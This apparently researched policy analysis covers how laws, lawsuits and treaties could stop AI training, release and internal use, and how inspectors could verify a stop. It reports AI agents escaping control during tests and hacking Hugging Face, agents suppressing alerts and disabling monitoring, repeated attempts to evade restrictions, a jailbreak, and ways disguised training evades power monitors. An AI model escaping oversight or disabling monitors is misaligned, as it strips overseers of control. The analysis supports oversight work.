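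The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, five days before OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. For models already on sale in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 93 refers to "making available on the market". The Act defines this as supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge, according to SpringLex's annotated copy, *Article 93 Power to request measures*. The Commission could have kept Astra from European customers in September, but OpenAI could still have trained the model and sold it elsewhere. The power to request risk reduction may go further. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce risks from development as well as from sale and use,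 so the Commission could perhaps demand better security for the weights or closer monitoring of internal use. It would have to evaluate the model first, which takes time.

It is unclear whether any of this applies to a model that a company uses only internally. The Act's duties generally begin when a model goes on the EU market. Its recitals, explanatory passages that help courts interpret it, exempt a developer's own model if it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. But they also state that models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant duties. They then exclude models used only for research and development before release. A model that reviews the code of a public chatbot might count as essential to a product, while one that only designs its successor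 probably would not.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice covers development and use as well as sale. Under Measure 4.2, signatories may proceed with a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again before proceeding. The company can restart once the risks are acceptable, but it both defines "acceptable" and decides whether its model qualifies.

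OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, and Meta declined. Following the Code is one way to show compliance with the Act. The Commission therefore could not fine a company just for breaking Measure 4.2, but it could treat the breach as a sign that the company had failed its legal duty to reduce risks. As a signatory, OpenAI presumably had to judge the risk acceptable before it let some Astra training continue in August. Under the Code, companies send their detailed reasoning to the Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

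### State laws that enforce a company's own rules

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The law does not list dangerous abilities that require a stop. But because developers must comply with their own frameworks, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if a company keeps training when its framework commits it to stopping.

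A company can limit this risk by promising less. It can also change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The instruction in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* to halt development of a Critical model may not be enforceable in this way if only the company's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* counts under SB 53. The law also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, which might give the attorney general another argument.

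The framework must also cover internal use. A large developer has to explain how it reviews risks and safeguards before it uses a model "extensively internally", and how it handles a model that gets around oversight. It sends the state a summary of its assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choice. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The definition of these incidents leaves a large gap, because theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death, injury or some other catastrophic harm.

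The duties to report incidents and avoid misleading statements apply to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model that takes more than 10²⁶ operations. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework and send summaries about internal use to the state. If each of the 50,000 chips in the earlier example does 400 trillion useful operations a second, the cluster would do about 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 54 days, slightly below the threshold. But the law also counts RL and fine-tuning, so four more days of RL on the same chips would be enough to cross it.

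New York briefly went further with the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). The version the legislature passed in 2025 prohibited a company from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it defined "deploy" to include the developer's own use. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On March 27, 2026, she signed the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a replacement modeled on SB 53.

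| | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as finally enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to hold back a dangerous model | Yes, for release and internal use | Only if the company's own framework contains one |
| Work exempt from that duty | Training and evaluation | Not applicable |
| Court orders to stop | The attorney general could seek them | The Act provides only for penalties |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
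| Distilled models | Included if their training cost more than $5 million in computing | No separate rule |

The final version contains one prohibition of its own. From January 1, 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the new oversight office's costs. "Develop" presumably includes training. But the statement mainly lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and nothing in the Act lets the office reject a complete statement because the model is dangerous. The penalty specific to failing to file is $1,000 a day, while the 50,000-chip cluster costs about $3 million a day.

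The states may also lose some of this power. DWT considers both laws prime targets for a federal challenge, because an executive order by President Trump directs agencies to oppose state AI laws they judge too burdensome. Trump's proposed national framework would go further and override state laws that regulate "AI development", as a law halting training would have to do.

### California's suit against OpenAI

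California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied mainly on older laws when he sued OpenAI on November 16. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a whole community shares, such as a factory polluting a river. These laws do not depend on whether a company has released its product.

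That helps Bonta because the harm he describes came from training and testing. He accuses OpenAI of deliberately omitting or removing safeguards during experiments, and of missing signs before the Hugging Face attack that agents had already escaped. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

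Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger to the public. He also wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's operating company. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against each defendant, the penalties would come to at most $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. They could be far higher if it counted a violation for every customer OpenAI had misled about its safety.

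The orders could matter more. A judge might require OpenAI to isolate its tests better, or forbid tests of dangerous models until it does. If RL runs have the same weaknesses as the tests, an order could also interrupt training. But judges usually try to order only what is needed to end a nuisance, and OpenAI can point to the isolation and monitoring it has added since July. Bonta answers that the danger continues. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he cites OpenAI's October finding that agents in internal use were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

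Lawsuits are also slow. Bonta sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. By then OpenAI had finished its two-week pause, restarted its largest run and released Astra. Unless a judge grants a temporary order, the models in dispute will probably be obsolete before the case ends.

### The export order against Anthropic

In June, the federal government made Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, and the company had not agreed, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent a letter applying export controls to both models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

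Export law can treat showing a technology to a foreigner in California as an export, which is why the order also applied to people inside the country. But the law concerns who receives a technology, so it gave the Commerce Department no obvious way to stop Anthropic from training the models further or letting American employees use them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order. An official told Axios that access should stay locked until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, a condition Anthropic could do little to meet by changing its model. But the government lifted the order after Anthropic had trained a new classifier.

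### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to give the government an explicit emergency power. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted W. Lieu, 2026) states that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" in June. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

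The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company that operates a covered AI system, makes it available to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A system is covered if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. The cluster in the earlier example would pass that figure on day 34 of its 54-day run. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer could build an equally capable model a year later for $54 million and avoid the law. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year, which might close that gap.

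Each company would have to be able to do four things:

1. Stop inference.
2. End users' access.
3. Suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use.
4. Shut the system down.

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as throttling the model (slowing it down or giving it fewer chips), disabling one ability, or switching customers to an older version. These resemble the deployment corrections that O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023.

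The Secretary, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency, could order any of the four main actions after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
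- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls loss of control.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". That exception might exclude the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a cybersecurity test. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the break-in, but the text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident. The government could argue that the test stopped being structured once the models escaped. The bill supports that argument by defining red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, but it does not define "other structured testing".

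The June order might not qualify either. Its apparent cause was a demonstration that a person could get around Fable 5's safeguards. A user who tricks a model into writing an attack has not necessarily made it hide anything or pursue a goal of its own, and nobody reported large damage. The bill would therefore give the government a clearer power than export law does, but that power might not cover either of the cases its sponsors cite.

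A company that disobeyed an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, and other violations could cost up to $2 million a day. For a company with sales of $50 billion a year, $20 million is about 15 percent of daily revenue. The bill excuses a violation that results from a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this provision would excuse a company whose kill switch failed in an emergency, provided it repaired the switch within that time.

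### Training runs, unreleased models and stored weights

The bill never mentions training. An emergency order must be "proportionate" and "may include" the four actions, so the Secretary could argue that the list is not complete and that a pause in training is also proportionate. A company would probably contest this in court. But even an order limited to inference could interrupt reinforcement learning, which requires running the model, though pretraining could continue.

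It is less clear whether the bill covers unreleased models. A company is covered because of a system it sells, but its duties then apply to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which seems to include its other expensive models, even those no customer has used. On that reading, Homeland Security could have ordered OpenAI to stop running Astra in August if a covered incident had occurred. OpenAI could argue that the bill applies only to the systems that bring in the revenue. On either reading, the bill would not cover a laboratory that built a very capable model and sold nothing.

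A company under an emergency order would have to preserve the model's weights and records of the system's operation. This would help investigators and prevent the company from destroying evidence. The FTC, by contrast, has ordered companies to delete models. But the bill doesn't require the company to protect the weights from theft or leave them unchanged, so it could presumably save one copy for the government and keep training another.

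California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was clearer on most of these points. The table compares its "full shutdown" with the Kill Switch Act.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | SB 1047's "full shutdown" |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Not mentioned | Must stop |
| Unreleased model | Probably included if the company sells another covered system | Must stop |
| Fine-tuned copies | Not mentioned separately | Must stop, with some limits |
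| Copies outside the developer's control | Not addressed | Excluded |
| Stored weights | The company must preserve them | May remain in storage |
| When the ability must exist | After Homeland Security writes the rules | Before training begins |
| Who starts the shutdown | The Secretary can order it | The developer, under its own written conditions |

SB 1047 required a developer to be able to stop everything. It gave no official an emergency power to order a stop, though the attorney general could have asked a court to order one. The Kill Switch Act would create that emergency power but apply it to fewer activities. Neither would clearly cover distillation. SB 1047 defined derivatives as modified or unmodified copies of the original model, and a distilled student model has its own weights. The first RAISE Act covered distillation better, by naming it and setting a lower cost threshold for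 it.

### How far an emergency power should reach

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act argue that no current law ensures that a company can shut down its most powerful systems, or gives the government a clear way to make it do so. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, quoted by Lieu's office, said customers would trust AI more if there were a reliable way to stop it. The June episode supports the case for a written procedure. The Commerce Department wanted to limit a hacking risk, but the law it used deals with foreigners, so Americans who were not the target also lost access.

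A written procedure can still leave officials too much discretion. Three of the bill's four triggers require no actual harm. In the earlier example based on Mythos Preview, a company's agents could make almost 100 attempts a day to get around a restriction. If even a few of these counted as covered incidents, the Secretary would have grounds for an order nearly every day, and the main limit would be that the order must be proportionate. The company would have to obey while it appealed. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, could wait up to five days for an answer, and would have 60 days from the order to petition a federal appeals court. The bill does not set an end date for the order or specify what the company must show before it can switch the model back on.

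Mistakes would harm customers. In June, hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks over what may have been a minor jailbreak. A sudden shutdown could do more damage if power companies or hospitals depended on the model. The bill tells the Secretary to consider this danger when writing the rules.

These objections apply less to a short stop in training or internal testing. No outside customer loses a service, and a developer that saves checkpoints regularly loses at most an hour or so of computing when it cancels a run. The July attack also came from models under test, so a power limited to customers' use would not have covered it. But officials know little about models that a company has not released, and a long stop would be expensive and might interrupt the safety tests that could show whether the alarm was justified.

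Another difficulty is that an emergency order would probably have come too late to stop the Hugging Face attack. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and the California Attorney General notes that OpenAI claims to have learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch, days later. The bill would then give a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. An order could still have prevented another attack while engineers repaired the test environment. For that purpose, a two-week order covering internal runs with code execution or internet access would have been more useful than one that cut off customers. OpenAI chose roughly that response on its own, but no official could have required it to.

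## What would proposals for a general pause or ban stop?

The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials stop one company's model after an incident. A general pause or ban would apply to every developer, including those whose models have done no harm. An open letter in 2023 proposed pausing only some training. A Senate bill from March 2026 would stop only construction, while another from September would forbid anyone to keep certain models.

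### The 2023 open letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

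A laboratory that complied could have kept selling GPT-4 and using it for anything, and could have released a stronger model if it had already finished training one. The letter explicitly did not ask for a pause in AI development in general, and it encouraged researchers to spend the time making existing systems safer and more reliable.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". If the phrase refers to the computation used in training, a laboratory could have trained smaller models with better methods, and some of those might have outperformed GPT-4. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the phrase refers to ability, even modest fine-tuning that improved GPT-4 would have broken the pause.

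### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes tying a pause to test results instead of a date. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities, and a model would fail if it had them. Each time a model failed, its developer would pause certain research and development activities and notify the other developers, who would pause related activities of their own. Researchers would analyze the dangerous ability and put precautions in place, and work would resume once it met agreed safety thresholds.

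Which work stops depends on how the participants interpret "certain" and "related". Suppose one company's model turns out to be very good at breaking into computer systems. That company would presumably stop training and selling it. But a competitor halfway through pretraining a similar model may have no hacking project to stop, because much of this ability comes with general skill at writing code. If "related" work means projects aimed at hacking, the competitor carries on and probably has a model with similar abilities a few months later. If "related" work includes training any model likely to develop the same ability, one company's test result could stop the largest training runs across the industry.

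When OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August 2026, Anthropic and Google had no duty to respond. Under coordinated pausing, they would have had to pause related work too, so OpenAI would have lost less ground by reporting what it had found. The drawback is that every participant has a reason to hope that nobody tests very thoroughly, because one company's findings could pause work at the others.

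Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, they could sign an agreement to pause, one auditor could test all their models, or the law could require them to test and pause. A shared auditor would make careless testing harder. An agreement might be illegal, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products. Alaga and Schuett consider this a major obstacle.

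### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act forbids

In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* quotes him telling them to "pause AI development", but the quoted passage does not specify whether they should stop training, sales or internal use. The bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on September 23 is much more specific. It would permanently ban superintelligence, ban systems with certain warning signs, and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI.

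Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or if it could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or loss of power. Three weeks earlier, Sanders and Casar had proposed a wider definition in a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It included systems able to "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks, which many models already on sale could arguably do.

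The new wording leaves open whether a system has to beat an average person or the best expert in each field, and current models are much closer to beating the average person. Sanders described superintelligence as "smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control", in a post quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. The bill sets a lower bar, because it doesn't require a system to be smarter than every human or to operate independently.

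The ban on systems that show warning signs, which the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", would affect far more models. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) explains that a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and for a system to modify its own functions. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of the six, and "deploy" includes a company's internal use.

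Because the ban covers possession, a developer could not comply by switching off a precursor model and storing its weights securely. It could delete the weights, though this would destroy evidence that investigators might need. It might also try to train the trait out of the model, but it would need permission, since it would otherwise be developing a banned model. According to the sponsors' summary, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

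The ban on possession could also affect people and companies outside laboratories, such as a student who has downloaded an open-weight model or a cloud company that stores the file. Reason points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so the student might not be liable, but an engineer who had read the model's test results might be. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison, and the sponsors propose a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

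### Would it ban present models?

Reason argues that the bill would already outlaw the leading companies' models. It cites the sponsors' September press release, which said today's models can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursors.

Some of the other traits look at least as common. Nearly any chatbot can deceive people if a user asks it to bluff in a game, and a coding agent that rewrites its own instructions is arguably modifying its own functions. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 because it could not rule out that a model would give significant help with weapons. A court might read the list more narrowly and count a trait only if it could lead to superintelligence, but a company that relied on that would be taking a large risk.

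When Casar presented the bill, he told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. This suggests that a program that reads X-rays would remain legal, but the assurance may not cover the general models in Reason's objection. The sponsors may accept that some of those would be illegal. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents the bill as a response to recent incidents in which AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped control and broke into other companies' systems, and a ban that left such models alone would do little to address those incidents.

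The bill would go much further than earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause, although the same announcement quotes those promises and claims that the bill would hold companies "to their words". OpenAI's instruction to halt applies only to a Critical model and lasts until OpenAI has specified its safeguards. Under the bill, a model with even one listed trait would be illegal no matter how well the company guarded it.

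Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for a law, but it does not deal with foreign competitors. For that, the bill would direct the new department to seek international agreements with the State Department's help.

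### The pause on advanced AI

The bill's temporary pause is easier to apply because it uses a numerical threshold, covering systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. It starts at once and, in Stan's account, lasts until the new department is fully staffed and has written its rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

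The 50,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples would reach 10²⁵ operations on the sixth day of a run. The pause would not cover shorter runs, so a company could do one after another with steadily better methods. It could also keep improving its products without new training, unless the precursor ban applied. Because the sponsors describe a pause in *development*, a company might argue that it could sell a finished model during the pause, though it would need approval to sell it afterward.

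The pause has no end date, and companies could not resume until the Trump administration had built a new regulator. President Trump has resisted greater oversight of AI (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). His administration could leave the regulator's posts empty and prolong a pause it dislikes, or fill them quickly and write lax rules. The bill is unlikely to pass the present Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

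### Stopping construction

In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had tried another approach, a bill that would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers in order to slow AI development until national safeguards existed (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) defines these centers broadly, as any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, or any site with more than 20 megawatts of capacity that either has liquid cooling for its hardware or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 20 megawatts is enough for roughly 14,000 chips. Construction that had already begun would also have to stop.

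Existing clusters could keep running. A developer could start a new training run on them the next day, release the resulting model and use it internally without restriction. But the ban on upgrades would gradually have an effect. The definition includes equipment such as server racks, so replacing racks with faster ones would probably count as an upgrade. Replacing a broken chip with an identical one presumably would not.

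In Anthropic's illustration of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the same gain would take two years. Companies could delay the slowdown by moving chips from serving customers to training. Sending new chips abroad would be harder, because the bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws.

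The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws meeting a long list of conditions and explicitly ended it. One condition is federal approval of AI products before release. Others require that new data centers create union jobs, do not raise electricity bills and have the consent of nearby communities. The moratorium could therefore continue after Congress passed strict safety rules if Congress had not also settled who benefits from AI. The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on March 25.

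### The draft international agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would jointly limit training, research and chips. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and post-training above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would have to be reported to an international technical body beforehand.

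These limits are very low. The table converts them, and two from American legislation, into time on the 50,000-chip cluster.

| Operations | Rule that uses the number | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53: duties for developers | 58 days |
| 10²⁵ | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause | 5.8 days |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft: ban on training | 14 hours |
| 10²³ | MIRI draft: ban on post-training | 83 minutes |
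| 10²² | MIRI draft: report before training | 8 minutes |

Without the separate limit on post-training, a company could take a model it had finished before the agreement and keep making it more capable.

Groups of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in facilities open to monitoring, and governments would also monitor the production of new chips. The threshold of 16 fits the training limits, because 16 chips each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, as in the cluster example, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A few such chips outside monitored facilities are therefore not much of a threat, as long as training methods stay about as efficient as they are now.

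Training methods would keep improving if research continued. A run of 10²⁴ operations uses about a twentieth of GPT-4's computation, but with efficiency tripling every year, a run of that size would produce a comparable model in less than three years. This is why the draft also bans research into better training methods, new approaches to AI, and faster chips. It also bans work on methods that spread a run across many small sites, because they would make the agreement harder to monitor. None of the other proposals restricts research so directly, and these bans are the draft's most intrusive part. A mathematician might break the rule by publishing a more efficient optimizer, even without training a dangerous model.

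MIRI's draft would generally let people keep using the models they already have, because Scher and colleagues want to preserve many of the benefits of current AI. On this point the draft is less restrictive than a bill that forbids possession, even though MIRI is often described as wanting to shut AI down.

### One company under every proposal

Suppose a company has trained a model with 10²⁶ operations but has not released it. The model writes most of the company's code for its products and research. The company sells an older model and is about to start training a successor on its 50,000 chips.

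| Proposal | Training | Release of the new model | Internal use | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | No successor for six months; possibly no further RL either | Allowed | Allowed | May keep |
| Coordinated pausing, if the model fails its tests | Stops, at least for this model | Presumably stops | Depends on which activities the developers listed | May keep |
| Ban Act, pause only | Stops at 10²⁵ operations | Arguable during the pause; needs approval afterward | Product code allowed; work on the successor stops | May keep |
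| Ban Act, if the model is a precursor | Stops | Banned | Banned | Must go, or lose the trait |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Allowed on existing chips | Allowed | Allowed | May keep |
| MIRI draft agreement | Stops above the limits | Probably allowed on monitored chips | Product code allowed; banned research stops | May keep |

Under coordinated pausing, the company would also have to stop related work if a competitor's model failed. Under the Ban Act, it might also lose the older model if that model had one of the traits.

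Whether the new model is a precursor could decide whether the company has to change its schedule or destroy its best product. Writing most of the code does not settle this, since Google DeepMind's AI was writing most of the code there in October without significantly accelerating Google DeepMind's research as a whole. A lawyer could argue that such a model had neither automated research nor greatly accelerated it.

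Anthropic would have a harder time making that argument. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August 2026, Anthropic's AI systems were completing 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. If that 26 percent took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. In November, however, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it.

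Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" that would cover only recursive self-improvement, AI that designs and builds better AI, and thinks it might attract Republican support. Applied to this company, it might stop the model from working on its successor without affecting the release or the weights. The existing bill is a poor starting point because, as Reason notes, it uses the term once and never defines it. A definition based on the code's purpose would be hard to apply in a company where the same agent repairs the billing page and speeds up the training software. A definition based on measured acceleration of AI development would avoid that problem, but the company might already have the successor by the time anyone could measure the acceleration.

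## How could an outsider check that a stop had happened?

A rule that stops some kind of AI work needs someone outside the company who can tell whether the work has stopped. When OpenAI held back its largest training run in August 2026, outsiders had little evidence beyond the company's own announcements. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has withdrawn a public chatbot, but they cannot confirm that it has deleted a model's weights, because nobody can prove that no copy remains.

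### Withdrawn and withheld products

A regulator can check that a company has withdrawn a model from public use by trying to use it. The regulator could open ordinary accounts in several countries and send requests through each cloud company that resells the model. Private access is harder to check. To find out whether 50 partners still have access to a model withheld from the public, the regulator would need the company's customer records or a partner willing to talk.

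A company could offer a withdrawn model under another name. Cryptography may eventually help outsiders check for this. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes proofs in which a provider commits to one model and then shows that a given response came from it. A company could use such proofs to show that customers' answers came from an older, permitted model, but this would not rule out private use of the newer one.

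### Telling training from inference

A large training run is harder to hide than a file because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives this as a reason to monitor computing hardware rather than data or algorithms.

Inspectors first have to know where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could start this immediately if they agreed to give access. New chips might later confirm their own location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay before each answer limits how far the chip can be from the server. But someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the answer.

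A register of chips doesn't show what the chips are being used for. If a company switched off a whole data center, a power meter would show it. But a company that stops one training run will usually use its chips for other work, so the inspector has to tell training from inference.

Chips draw power differently during training than during inference, because training includes extra steps, such as updating the weights. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. It was less accurate on some training that the researchers had disguised.

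*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same type of chip but checked only whether it was doing its declared work. The inspector records the chip's current during that work, and software raises an alarm if the current later differs from the recorded pattern. In the test, this monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, after a median of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

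An alarm from this monitor means only that the computing was undeclared, and it may not have been training. The monitor also raised alarms almost constantly during harmless non-AI computing. The more serious weakness is that if the operator tampers with the reference recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without giving any sign that something is wrong. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recording, spread it over several sessions and keep testing the monitor with work they know to be training.

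Both studies used a single chip, and neither included reinforcement learning (RL). During RL, many of the chips only run the model, so it is unclear whether these methods would detect the kind of training that OpenAI paused.

An inspector may have only one power meter for a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated this case. In its model of a data center, power rises while the chips compute and falls while they exchange gradients, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Software that looked for this cycle detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data. With a 1 percent false-alarm rate, checking every five minutes would produce about three false alarms a day.

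Some disguised runs went undetected over five minutes, but over a whole day the method caught at least 87 percent of them, under a stricter limit on false alarms. The most effective disguise also increased the computing needed for small-scale training by 93 to 267 percent. If the same increase applied to the $162 million run in the earlier example, hiding it would raise the cost to between $313 million and $595 million. These results come from simulations, however, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would also trigger the alarm. Steps on Meta's cluster took about 20 seconds, so an inspector there might have to look for a much slower rhythm.

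Power is a poor measure of how much computing has been done, because the energy used per operation varies widely. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this variation on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power meter alone could not rule out more hidden work than the machine could have done in total in its declared number format. With the strictest extra conditions, including a chance to re-run the declared work, the most that could be hidden fell to 5.9 percent of capacity, equivalent to about 3,000 of 50,000 chips. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, 3,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations, the training limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, in about ten days.

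### Training logs and network limits

An inspector can check declared training more directly by repeating some of it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a training transcript, which contains the data, the settings and the checkpoints saved during the run. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the inspector repeats only samples of it.

*SciCheck* (2026) has the developer divide a training run into segments and record a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. A random draw decides which segments to check only after the developer has committed to these hashes. The inspector starts from the saved weights, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the recorded one. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) accepts a match within a small tolerance.

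The 54-day run would have about 2,360 segments, one for each checkpoint. If 5 percent of them were false, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one false segment. Repeating those 60 on the same cluster would take 33 hours and cost about $4 million. The inspector would need a computing center that both sides trusted, since the developer would not want its data and weights to leak. The inspector would also have to be able to tell that a repeated segment was false, and researchers have forged transcripts that passed an early version of this kind of check.

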